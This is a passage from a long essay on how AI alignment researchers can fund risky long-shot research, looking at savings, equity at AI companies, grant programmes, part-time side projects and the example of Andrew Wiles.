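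A researcher considering a long shot faces much the same worry as these women did. The job guarantee differs from savings because it protects against exclusion rather than lost pay. In the five-period example, it would reduce the chance of being shut out of the field to nearly zero. An AI company or a safety nonprofit could offer researchers a year's unpaid leave for a long shot and hold their jobs open. Sweden already requires employers to give employees up to six months' leave to try starting a business. A year would suit an open problem that a mathematician can attack directly, but not a theory that takes five years to test.

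Some people can arrange a guarantee themselves. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the four business students who founded the glasses company Warby Parker. All four had accepted jobs to start after graduation, in case the company didn't look promising by then. A fellow with a job offer could ask to start six months late and spend that time on a long shot.

None of this shows that the extra risks were good ones. Starting a business is also a crude measure of boldness, since a woman who leaves a bank to do bookkeeping for local shops counts the same as one who invents something.

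### The cost of relying on people with money

If only people with savings attempt long shots, the field draws from a much smaller group. Suppose 1,000 people have the ability to work on a theory of agents and 100 of them can afford three years without pay. If talent is unrelated to savings, there is a 90% chance that the best of the 1,000 isn't among those 100.

American universities have long drawn many of their academics from high-income families. In *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024) matched lists of academics from 1900 to 1969 with the census records of their childhood homes. They traced 46,139 people and estimated each father's income from his occupation and other census details. About half of the academics came from the top fifth of families by income, and fewer than 5% came from the bottom fifth. The imbalance was worse than in medicine or law, and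 it hardly changed over the seven decades.

Among people who became scientists, those from poorer families did somewhat more unusual work. Abramitzky and colleagues counted papers that introduced a word new to the scientific literature, which suggests a new concept. Scientists whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income published 17% more such papers than those whose fathers were at the 75th. Academics from poorer backgrounds published about as much as others on average, but they were more likely both to publish nothing and to be in the top 1%. The researchers say this may make them "riskier hires".

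One would expect that pattern from people who take long shots, and it appears among those with less family money, though new words are only a rough sign of new ideas. So wealth may help people get into research without making them bolder once they are there. But anyone who became a professor despite a poor background in 1938 was probably exceptional to begin with. All these people also had university salaries, whatever their family's wealth, so the study can't show what they would have done on savings alone.

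Scientists from poorer backgrounds also get less recognition. Their papers received fewer citations, and scientists with fathers at the 75th percentile were about 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize than those with fathers at the 25th. The nomination gap remained when Abramitzky and colleagues compared people with similar publications and citations. Somebody has to recognise that a long shot in alignment has worked, so a researcher without connections might succeed and still get little from it.

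The disadvantage can continue after people have earned the same degree. *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2024) compared people with doctorates from the same university and field. First-generation college graduates were 13% less likely to get tenure at a top research university than those who had a parent with a non-doctoral graduate degree. Money is only one possible reason, since parents with graduate degrees can also tell their children how academic careers work.

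### Will wealthy AI researchers make the bets?

Many of the alignment researchers who now have enough money to risk a long-shot project work at AI companies, or recently did. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that in at least eight sales. Anthropic held its first sale in May 2025 and another in early 2026.

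Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, employee stock and options were worth about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026) reports that at least 400 early employees stood to have $100 million or more.

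The average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher has. It is calculated before tax and the price employees pay to turn options into shares, and early staff with very large holdings raise it. Someone who joined in 2026 may own very little outright. But someone left with 1% of the average after tax and other costs would have about $439,000, enough for nine years at $4,000 a month. These researchers would give up far more pay than most by leaving, but they would miss it less. On the earlier assumption about satisfaction, someone with $20 million who forgoes another $3 million loses less than a sixth as much satisfaction as the researcher who spends $36,000 out of $60,000.

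Company shares do have drawbacks as a source of independence. A fall in the share price would shorten the time a researcher could live on them. Owning them could also make the researcher reluctant to pursue an idea that implies the company should stop what it is doing. One critic of the field estimates that more than half of its talent works at frontier companies, and believes this influences how hard people there think alignment is. Someone who resigns but keeps the shares no longer answers to a manager there, but still has a financial interest in the company's success.

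In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety researchers to leave these companies. He argued that their work there wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thought government regulation wouldn't arrive in time, and he invited people to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

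Bengio's offer is therefore closer to a job with another employer than to self-funded research. A person who moves to LawZero has a salary, colleagues and an agenda that others have largely set. The move could still be a long shot, but it doesn't require the person to be rich, and it could be easier to explain to a later employer than three years of working alone.

The best-known recent departures aren't clear examples of self-funded bets either. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would soon join METR. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Some people may be quietly living on their shares while they work on a theory, but they have no reason to announce it until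 they have results. The listing was also only a few weeks ago, and employees of newly listed companies often have to wait months before they can sell their shares.

There is a serious case for staying. Bengio accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. Understanding how a frontier model represents its goals may require access to its internals, along with computing power that even a rich individual would hesitate to buy. Those who stay can also object to a release while it can still be changed. Staying does not mean that someone thinks the risk is small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon gives a less flattering account of why people stay, describing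 colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

How much a researcher loses by leaving an AI company depends on the research idea. Someone with an ambitious idea for interpreting the largest models would probably do better to stay and argue for time to pursue it, because savings can't buy access to a private model. Someone working on agent theory needs a few good colleagues, AI tools that anyone can rent, and several years without a manager asking for results. Selling some shares may be enough to make that possible.

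## How do grant-funded independent researchers fit in?

Researchers who can't live on savings can still work without an employer if a funder pays them. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, describes this arrangement at its most attractive. At 29, he set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually got a decision in about a month.

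### What a grant provides

Wentworth could apply so quickly because he had already written most of what the funder needed to read. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and got his first grant in late 2019. He thought someone with the same background who had already settled on alignment would need only a few months. According to his summary of one fund manager's view, successful applicants usually either showed that they understood the alignment problem, in the application or in public writing, or had a reference from someone the managers trusted. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing.

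Before getting any results, a researcher can explain in writing which problem matters most and what success would look like. Funders can then understand the plan even if they won't be able to evaluate the work for years. This helps with a first grant, but probably less with a third, when the funder can ask what became of the plan.

Wentworth's money came from the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2022 and early 2023, most of the fund's stipends for alignment research lasted between three months and a year, and their size varied widely. One researcher in Buenos Aires got $6,000 for six months, while Jeremy Gillen, now at Resolution, got $40,000 for six months. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, got $100,000 for two years, and Wentworth got $180,000 for one. Fund managers often aimed for about 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry, especially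 if the person was unproven.

The stipend also has to cover health insurance, an office and administrative help, which an employer would normally provide but the fund didn't. Tax rules depend on the country and on how the funder words the grant. An American who counts as self-employed for tax purposes pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. On $90,000 that comes to about $12,700 before income tax, compared with about $6,900 for an employee earning the same amount.

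Independent researchers have no manager. Wentworth says they must work out for themselves what to do and how to be useful, usually without an existing agenda to follow. He regards this as a big advantage for the right sort of person. But they also have no next post lined up, so they have to start looking for new funding well before their current grant runs out.

### Where the money comes from

The Long-Term Future Fund started small in 2017. According to *Major donation long term future fund application extended* (2019), one donation brought the fund's available money to about $1.2 million, more than it had given away in its whole history. The fund later began accepting applications year-round, for $1,000 to $500,000 and sometimes more. When Wentworth wrote his account, the fund was complaining that it had too few good projects to support.

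Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for this kind of work fell. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its standard to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 it had put on hold about 40% of the applications that met the new standard. One applicant reported emailing twice in four months without getting a reply. Two researchers who had done equally good work could therefore have had very different chances of renewal, depending on whether their grants ended in 2021 or 2023.

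In 2026 the fund's managers decided to close it. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure, including the arrival of other funders and the managers' wish to do other work. It also says that some of the grants its author most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

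The closure matters most to people whose work is hard to judge. A manager who has followed a theorist for three years may understand why an abandoned definition was progress, but a new funder has to learn this from an application. Some of that knowledge will survive, because several of the former managers still make grants elsewhere.

EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million, enough to pay about ten people $100,000 each for a year. Oliver Habryka, one of the old fund's managers, has launched a platform where several donors consider the same applications and jointly fund those they like. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, predicts that donors will give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, though organisations will compete with individuals for it.

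The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up, makes much larger grants but is harder for independent researchers to use. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole grant. Independent researchers could apply, but the programme would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. Career changers without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to get approval.

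The first round drew more than 800 applications, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 awards, a success rate of about 7%. The three projects it describes in detail come from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford and from Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. It also promised another round in the summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A researcher who had planned their year around the summer round would have needed another source of income.

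Coefficient Giving funds individuals mainly to help them enter the field or change direction within it. The terms below applied in the second half of 2026, except the Alignment Project's, which are from its 2025 round.

| Source | Size or length | Wait for a decision | Open to individuals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | No published target yet | Yes |
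| Lightcone Commons | Donors decide | Two months from the first deadline; rounds planned every three months | Yes |
| Career transition funding | Three to six months in most of its self-study examples | About six weeks | Yes, to build or change a career |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, usually for 6 to 24 months | About two months from the first deadline | Closed; required a host |

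The application for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is even shorter than Wentworth's seems to have been. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a brief budget, a CV, any academic transcripts and a few other answers. But an independent researcher can't expect to live on transition grants for ten years. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists no open programme designed to pay individuals for continuing alignment research, and says the organisation rarely funds proposals it hasn't asked for.

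Waiting times are a particular problem for short grants. Lightcone Commons set a deadline of 22 August for its first round, promised recommendations by 22 October, and gave donors another two months to send the money. On that timetable, someone with a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one after only two months of work, when a researcher on a long-shot project would have little to report.

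### Who loses what when a project fails

A funder that makes many grants can bear to lose one when a project fails. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that an occasional large success will make up for the rest. It is in a similar position to the professor with six students on long shots, who will probably see at least one succeed even though most fail.

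A grant protects the researcher while it lasts, because their pay doesn't depend on the result. They lose that security at renewal, when the funder looks at what they produced.

A gap in income after a grant can be expensive. A six-month grant of $40,000 pays about $6,700 a month. If the researcher's next income arrives four months after the grant ends, the money has to last ten months, at $4,000 a month before tax. The researcher may also have few results to show the next funder.

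Some grant conditions affect how easily a researcher can prepare for the gap. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which predate its renaming as Coefficient Giving, someone who takes a full-time job early normally returns the money for the unused months, so leaving for a better post carries little financial penalty. Someone who takes a part-time job keeps the wages but must make up the missing study hours or return the funding for them. For example, a person with $30,000 for six months of full-time study might work 20 hours a week elsewhere for the last two months. They would then either study for a seventh month without extra funding or return $5,000.

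The Alignment Project's terms shift more of the risk away from the funders. The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones, so the host or the researcher has to cover the first month's costs. They may also ask for part of the money back if a recipient can't complete a project and has no valid reason. Researchers can avoid this when an idea turns out to be wrong if their milestones allow for that result. For example, it would be reckless for a theorist to promise to find the right definition, but they could promise a written analysis of three candidates, which they can deliver even if all three fail.

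### The trouble with paying for one project

One independent researcher complained that the field had no real plan for supporting people over many years except by funding organisations. He thought a first grant was quite easy to get, but that after a year or two a researcher had to either find a job at a large lab or hope to win new funding every year, which would be stressful even if possible.

He objects that a project grant treats the researcher like a contractor who can stop their usual work, spend a year on a project and then return. An alignment researcher might first need at least a year of study. Those two years could destroy most of their chances in their old career, and few other projects may need what they have learned.

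Even researchers with good prospects are unlikely to keep their funding for ten years without a break. Someone with an 80% chance of renewal each year has a 13% chance of doing so, and someone with a 90% chance of renewal has a 39% chance. A researcher who loses a grant in year six may find it harder to go back to other work than one who loses it in year one, because they have specialised for longer.

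The complaint applies less to people who already have the skills. A mathematician on leave from a university can spend a year on one of Levine's open problems and then return to teaching. It also applies less to researchers whose skills other employers want. An independent researcher who spends two years running experiments on language models may even find it easier to get a job afterward.

### Who should do this?

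Wentworth thinks alignment suits independent researchers because nobody yet knows the right way to think about the problem. Employers usually hire people to advance an existing agenda, but he thinks the field needs people who aren't committed to one. He advises independent researchers to use knowledge that others in the field lack. His own work draws on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

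In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the programme's £27 million total. OpenAI says that independent teams can explore theoretical and speculative ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, and that such work would matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems. It also says its money has no influence on which projects the programme selects.

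Other defenders point out that independent researchers can criticise AI companies more freely. Someone hoping for a job at a company has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. Without grants, more people might join these companies because they offer the only available salaries.

In a widely read comment from early 2023, a researcher at the nonprofit FAR AI argued the opposite. They called independent research the default path for people who want to stay in the field but can't get a full-time post. They accepted that it suits some people, including Wentworth, but doubted that most could do well without supervision, structure and more experienced colleagues, and especially that newcomers could become senior researchers this way. They wrote that a mediocre doctorate at least leaves someone with a title, while two years of independent research without much output won't look good on a CV.

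Replies to the comment supported both sides. One person guessed that the best junior researchers could lead teams after a year or two of working on their own. Another had studied for nine months, worked independently for a few more, and narrowly missed getting jobs in London. Working alone had taught them some skills, but without feedback from experienced people, they found it hard to tell when to give up on an idea.

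The fund that paid many of these researchers later accepted part of the criticism. One of its managers wrote in 2024 that grantees often had a poor experience and that trainees probably benefited a lot from mentorship and from being in an organisation. The fund was shifting from beginners to people in mid-career or with some training. More than two thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort were applying to it, which fits the claim that grants had become a default. However, some of those fellows may have preferred independence, and others were probably also applying for jobs.

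Wentworth is closer to the sceptics than his enthusiasm suggests. He wrote mainly for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought usually required graduate-level knowledge but not necessarily a doctorate. He also thought the field had recruited too many very young people, because a broad technical background takes time to build. His remaining disagreement with the sceptics is mostly about whether a skilled person also needs colleagues.

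Neither side has good data. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had no public figures on what happened to people after it paid for their training, although it had begun to evaluate some of those grants. Coefficient Giving profiles four people it funded, all of whom did well, but it presumably chose to profile successes. One of them, Bryce Cai, planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in AI safety, but dropped the plan when the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. The grant gave him time to find an employer. That is a good use of a grant, but it is little evidence of whether he would have done well as an independent researcher.

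The case for independence is also weaker when an employer will pay for the same work. In 2021 few organizations hired agent theorists. Today an agent theorist could apply to ARC or to Resolution's Agent Foundations team, which offer colleagues as well as a salary. Independence still makes sense for someone who thinks both groups are asking the wrong questions, but that person will have the most trouble finding a referee.

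### Do funders discourage ambition?

In the exchange described earlier, Braun wrote that both jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. One commenter agreed about jobs, since AI companies tend to steer people towards their current problems, but not about funding. The commenter thought LessWrong readers were already too enthusiastic about ambitious new directions, and noted that Steven Byrnes, one of the researchers Braun admired, had funding for his theory of brain-like AI.

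Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company. His point was that funders have trouble judging proposals that lack short-term milestones and often come from people with no legible experience, not that ambitious researchers couldn't get grants at all. He didn't claim that funders could easily fix this. Another participant thought that ambitious proposals faced a higher bar, and that this was reasonable.

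A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the past year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. They counted only work by people who were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and knew the field's online literature well. The total is more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

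The grantmaker estimated this figure from memory and thought it was probably incomplete. Coefficient Giving had approved much of the money in the previous few months and hadn't yet paid all of it. The figure excludes non-mathematical ambitious work and combines grants to individuals and organisations, so it can't show how much independent researchers received. The grantmaker said that the figure didn't settle the dispute, and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on ambitious work.

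Some ambitious projects get money quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the funding 12 days after the first conversation, whereas its investigations typically take one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Much of what a funder would have to find out about an unknown theorist was already clear from Tsimerman's record.

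Braun's critic may be right that there is plenty of money for ambitious research, but Braun is right that individuals sacrifice a lot to do it. Their careers depend most on whether they can get another grant after an ambitious project fails. Nobody seems to have published the renewal rates needed to tell.

### Paying newcomers for several years

A reader pointed out that Benson-Tilsen's advice to newcomers is difficult to apply because the ability to make progress on the hardest problems is hard to recognize, sometimes even for the person who has it. A talented outsider might have to spend years on ordinary technical research to earn the chance to try something else.

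Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and said he didn't have a clear answer. He has suggested paying newcomers to spend one to four years investigating alignment from scratch. He called this "pretty expensive for everyone involved", but thought it was the obvious way to find out whether someone can contribute.

At $100,000 a year, supporting a newcomer for one to four years would cost $100,000 to $400,000. Supporting twenty people for four years would cost $8 million, eight times what the Transformative AI Fund started with. The total would be lower if people left when they weren't making progress, and Benson-Tilsen thinks most of them notice this fairly quickly. If 15 of the 20 left after one year, the total would fall to $3.5 million. But he also suspects that the work takes perseverance, so some of those 15 might have succeeded if they had stayed.

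A four-year grant would spare the newcomer three rounds of applications and leave time to study before starting a project. It would address the complaint about single projects better than any of the terms in the table. It wouldn't provide supervision, and it would only postpone the problem of the thin record. Someone who left after a year would have a short gap to explain, but someone who stayed for all four and failed would have spent about as long as many people spend on a doctorate, without getting the degree.

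## Does a safe main project make a risky side project affordable?

Few researchers can get a four-year grant, and some who could wouldn't want to stake four years on one idea. These researchers can instead pursue the long shot alongside a safe project. Someone might spend four days a week making sparse autoencoders more accurate and the fifth looking for a definition of "goal". The autoencoder work is a hedge, chosen because it will probably yield a paper even if the search for a definition fails. The researcher pursues the definition only for what it would be worth if the search succeeded. Many professors do a milder version of this after tenure, taking up new topics without dropping their old ones.

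### Four days safe, one day risky

In an invented two-year example, full-time work on the safe project gives a 90% chance of a publishable result, while full-time work on the long shot has a 10% chance of success and otherwise leaves nothing. If the researcher spends 80% of their time on the safe project and 20% on the long shot, the safe project still gets most of the time it needs, so its chance falls only to 85%. The long shot gets about five months of work, and the value of those months depends on how progress builds up.

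If progress is proportional to time, a fifth of the time gives a fifth of the chance, or 2%. The chance might be about 5% if the first hours matter most, which could happen if success depends mainly on having the right idea. A few weeks may be enough to think of it and check it for obvious flaws. But if the problem needs sustained concentration, the chance is close to zero, because the researcher spends each Friday working out where they left off the week before.

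| Plan | Safe result | Long shot works | Nothing to show after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe project only | 90% | – | 10% |
| Long shot only | – | 10% | 90% |
| Split, progress proportional to time | 85% | 2% | 15% |
| Split, first hours matter most | 85% | 5% | 14% |
| Split, long shot needs concentration | 85% | about 0% | 15% |

A researcher who splits their time has roughly a 15% chance of ending up with nothing, however progress builds up. That figure may be a little low, because it assumes that the last fifth of the researcher's time adds little to the safe project. If the safe project's chance of success fell in proportion to the time spent on it, to 72%, the chance of ending up with nothing would be a little over 25%, still far better than 90%.

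The safe paper also reassures employers who might otherwise suspect the researcher had been idle, and the researcher doesn't even have to mention the long shot. The side project may still hurt the researcher's chances with employers who count publications, since someone who could have finished five small papers in two years might finish four.

The value of the research varies much more. If a successful long shot is worth V safe results, the split beats full-time safe work when V times the long shot's chance of success exceeds 0.05, the loss on the safe project. V must exceed 2.5 if that chance is 2%, but only 1 if it is 5%. If the chance is zero, the split is worse whatever the value of V.

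Someone who thinks a theory of agents would be worth a hundred autoencoder papers should work on the theory full time rather than split their time. Full-time work is worth 10 safe results on average, while splitting their time is worth 2.85 or 5.85, or 0.85 if the problem needs concentration. By these values, the only reason to split their time is to protect their career.

The comparison is different for a whole field. Five researchers who each spend a fifth of their time on a long shot give long shots as much time in total as one full-time theorist whose four colleagues do only safe work. If progress is proportional to time, both groups can expect 0.1 successes. But the group that splits its time can expect 0.7 people with nothing to show, compared with 1.3 in the other group, and none of its members has to accept a 90% chance of failure. If the first hours matter most and the five try different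 ideas, they can expect 0.25 successes. If the problem needs concentration, they can expect none, and the field would do better to have one person work on it full time.

### Five hours a week

Benson-Tilsen has suggested an even smaller commitment. He told about ten people to get some sort of job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and start writing about it. If they made progress, they could do more and perhaps look for paid work. Five hours a week comes to 260 hours a year, or six and a half full-time weeks.

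He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone. It may have worked for some people who ended up at MIRI, including him, but at least some of them started in graduate school or in jobs unrelated to AI safety, such as ordinary software work. He guesses that people usually adopt their employer's opinions and lose the ability, motivation or spare energy to keep up an original investigation, though he calls this speculation. Ten people would be too few to settle the question, and anyone who gave up after a month had little reason to tell him.

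He is more definite about his own capacity, which he says is normally about 0.7 of a serious inquiry. If he pushes himself, he can sustain one for months or years, but "definitely not 2." If most people are like him, the long shot in the example has almost no chance whenever the main project also demands deep thought.

Benson-Tilsen advises doing some legible work on the side. For someone with room for only one inquiry, this can work only if the legible work isn't too absorbing. Improving an autoencoder might sometimes be undemanding enough, but managing six people probably wouldn't be.

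How the hours are scheduled also matters. If it takes two hours to get back into a problem, a researcher who works on the side project for one eight-hour day each week gets six useful hours, while one who spreads the same eight hours over four evenings gets none. A single five-hour session on a Saturday would give three.

If Benson-Tilsen's guess about employers is right, either kind of day job has drawbacks. A job in alignment can produce papers that other alignment employers will recognise, and it provides colleagues who can judge whether a theory makes sense. But it also exposes the researcher every day to one organisation's view of the problem. An unrelated job is less likely to change the researcher's mind about alignment, much as Einstein's job at the patent office left him free to think about physics. But after five years of ordinary software work, the researcher may look to an alignment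 employer like a programmer who does alignment research as a hobby, because the only evidence otherwise would be what they wrote in their five hours a week.

### Founders who kept their jobs

People who start a business while still employed use a similar hedge. In *Should I Quit My Day Job?*, Raffiee and Feng (2014) examined 2,198 periods of full-time self-employment by 1,093 people between 1994 and 2008, using a long-running survey of Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. In about a fifth of these periods, the person had first run the business alongside a paid job.

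Those who had started part-time were 33.3% less likely to give up at any given moment than those who had gone straight from a job to full-time self-employment. By the time half of those who went straight to full-time had given up, about 63% of those who started part-time would still be going. The result held after adjusting for age, education, income, industry and other differences.

However, the part-time group includes only people who later left their jobs. It leaves out anyone who tried a business at weekends, found no customers and dropped it. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people start part-time and 100 start full-time, and half of each group has a bad idea. Good businesses survive 60% of the time and bad ones 20%. In the full-time group, 40 businesses survive. In the part-time group, 35 of the 50 people with bad ideas notice and stop, and the other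 65 people quit their jobs. Of those 65 businesses, 33 survive, or 51%. The part-time group has a higher survival rate even though working part-time made no business better, and seven fewer of its businesses survive.

Raffiee and Feng regard this sorting as part of the benefit, because people learn whether an idea is good before they give up a salary for it. They also tested for hidden traits that might make people who start part-time more likely to survive, and found no sign of them. Their results also held when they compared different periods in the same person's life. But neither check accounts for the people who stopped early. They also measure survival from when someone goes full-time, and by then the part-time founders' businesses had already lasted for a while.

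For a researcher, stopping early is useful in itself. In the earlier five-period example, a long shot lost much of its value if the researcher was slow to recognise failure. A part-time trial reduces the financial loss from that delay because the salary continues. But while a founder learns from whether customers buy, a theorist working five hours a week may get no comparable signal for years unless someone who knows the subject reads the work.

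Experience seems to help people use the trial period. The drop in the chance of giving up was up to three times as large for people who had founded more businesses. Raffiee and Feng suggest that experienced founders are better at judging what they have learned. Similarly, a researcher who has already watched several ideas fail might get more out of a year of Fridays spent on a side project than a newcomer.

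In the study, people who disliked risk were less likely to go straight into full-time self-employment, but about as likely as anyone else to start part-time. People with less self-confidence were more likely to start part-time. If researchers are similar, the option of a side project could attract people who would never give up a salary for a long shot, including many who have no savings.

### What Andrew Wiles did

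The mathematician Andrew Wiles kept publishing safe work while he pursued a long shot, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had gone unproved for more than three centuries. He worked on it for seven years, announced a proof in 1993, and then needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair an error. According to Math with Bad Drawings' *three rules for tackling a world famous math problem* (2017), he hid his lack of new results by gradually publishing research he had saved up.

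Wiles gave almost all his research time to Fermat, though from outside this would have looked like an 80/20 split with the long shot as the small part. The documentary NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) says that he abandoned his other research. Singh's *The extraordinary story of Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) reports that Wiles, a professor at Princeton, stopped attending the usual conferences and cut his teaching to a minimum. The papers came from work he had already done. In the interview NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, Wiles says that nobody can focus for years without "undivided concentration", so by his account one day a week would not have been enough.

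A researcher with three finished but unpublished papers could release one every eight months while working on a long shot for two years. A newcomer, however, has nothing to release, and in a fast-moving field, an experiment on today's models soon goes out of date if it is held back.

It also hides the long shot from anyone who might later vouch for it. Wiles told one or two people at first, but they kept asking for news, so he stopped talking about it. Other mathematicians told NOVA that they had suspected nothing. They couldn't tell from his publications how he was spending his time, which is the hidden-action problem again. If the proof had failed, few people could have confirmed that he had worked hard on it. He would still have had his job at Princeton, but an independent researcher would have needed people who could vouch for the work.

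The problem itself gave Wiles some protection. As a young professional he had put Fermat's Last Theorem aside because he thought it was irresponsible to spend years on something that might lead nowhere. He changed his mind in 1986, when Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, an unsolved problem in mainstream number theory. Nobody knew how to prove the conjecture either, but partial results about it would be worth publishing. According to Math with Bad Drawings, he advises choosing a problem with "some structure", so that a failed attempt still produces other results.

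In the two-year example, a failed long shot leaves nothing to publish. If a failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of producing a publishable partial result, a researcher working on the long shot full-time would end with nothing 45% of the time rather than 90%. That is three times the risk of splitting time between the long shot and a safe project, but the researcher keeps the full 10% chance of success and can concentrate on one project.

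The open problems in Levine's survey have this kind of structure, but the question of what a value is has much less. Wiles's example of an irresponsible choice is whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6), because people have studied that question for two thousand years without giving it any more structure. Benson-Tilsen thinks hardly anyone has seriously investigated what values are. If so, the lack of structure is weaker evidence that the question is hopeless. But somebody would have to build the structure first, and Wiles's rule doesn't protect the person who tries.

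Wiles's case is also a success, so we can't tell from it how often seven years of concentration succeed. He told NOVA that the methods he needed might not have been invented for another hundred years, in which case he would have been on the right track and still failed.

### Taking turns

Alternating between safe and risky periods gives a long shot the same share of a career without breaking up the week. A researcher who splits every week 80/20 for ten years gives long shots two years in total. Someone who does safe work for eight years and then a long shot for two gives them the same amount of time. With the numbers used above, their chances of at least one success are:

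| How progress builds up | 80/20 split for ten years | Eight safe years, then two on one long shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to time | 10% | 10% |
| First hours matter most | 23% | 10% |
| Needs concentration | about 0% | 10% |

The split does best when the first hours matter most because each two-year stretch counts as an attempt at a new idea. But the researcher who alternates could also try five ideas, for about five months each, and have the same 23% chance. So alternating is at least as good for the research as splitting each week for someone who doesn't know how progress on a problem builds up.

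It is harder on the career, because the researcher has to pay for two years without a salary, or find a grant, and will probably have no results to show at the end. Eight years of safe work make this easier to survive, since they give the researcher time to save money and build a strong record, which an unexplained failure would damage less. But that is a long wait for someone who expects AI systems to take over most research before it ends.

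Shorter cycles reduce the wait and the gap, but a risky period can be too short to be useful. Wiles compared his work to exploring a dark mansion, where he would stumble around each room for about six months before he found the light switch. Someone with a similar problem needs at least six months at a stretch, which at a ratio of four to one means two years of safe work before each attempt. A professor might manage this with a sabbatical. An employee would need something like the year of unpaid leave described earlier.

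To return to safe work, a researcher also has to convince an employer that they will stay for a while. Recruiters already worry about fit and commitment when former founders apply, and a researcher who openly plans to leave every two years gives them good reason to worry. The 80/20 split avoids this problem if the employer allows it.

### If AI agents do the safe work

AI agents could free time for the risky project by taking over part of the safe one. If the autoencoder work needed only two days of the researcher's attention each week, three would be left for the long shot. If progress is proportional to time, the long shot's chance of success would then rise from 2% to 6%.

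For a problem that needs concentration, the gain from using agents depends on how often they need help. An agent that runs experiments for three days and then hands over the results leaves the researcher free to think. If it needs a decision every hour, the researcher may concentrate less well than if they had done the experiments themselves on other days.

The researcher also has to be able to keep the time AI saves. If employers respond to AI by expecting more papers, someone who spends that time on a theory of agents will look slow. Independent researchers have more control over their time, though their funders may also come to expect more.

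Agents can work on the long shot too. A theorist could propose a definition of "goal" on Friday and have agents search for counterexamples until the following week, making the start of the next session much more productive. This should help most where a computer can check the result. The theorist would still have to decide whether a definition that survives the search captures what people mean by a goal.

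### Who owns the side project?

An employee's side project may also belong to the employer. In *We Own What You Think*, Mohammadi and Rodriguez-Garnica (2025) studied the effects of Alcatel v. Brown, a ruling that strengthened employers' claims to employees' side projects in American states without laws protecting the employees. After the ruling, investors made fewer and smaller venture capital deals in those states, and fewer people with a graduate education ran businesses alongside their jobs. These part-time founders are probably the people in the study most similar to researchers with a long-shot side project.

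The effect on research could be smaller, because a theorist usually wants to publish an idea and doesn't need to assure investors about who owns it. But an employer that owns the idea may be able to keep it confidential. The researcher would then have nothing to show the next employer, even if the long shot worked.

Laws that protect employees' side projects may not help much in alignment. California's Labor Code stops employers from claiming inventions that employees develop entirely on their own time and with their own equipment, except when the inventions relate to the employer's business or research. A theorem may not count as an invention, though software that applies it might. Someone who improves autoencoders at an AI company during the week and writes software to detect an AI system's goals on weekends could easily fall within the exception. It would be safer for them to ask for written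 permission before the project produces anything the company might want.
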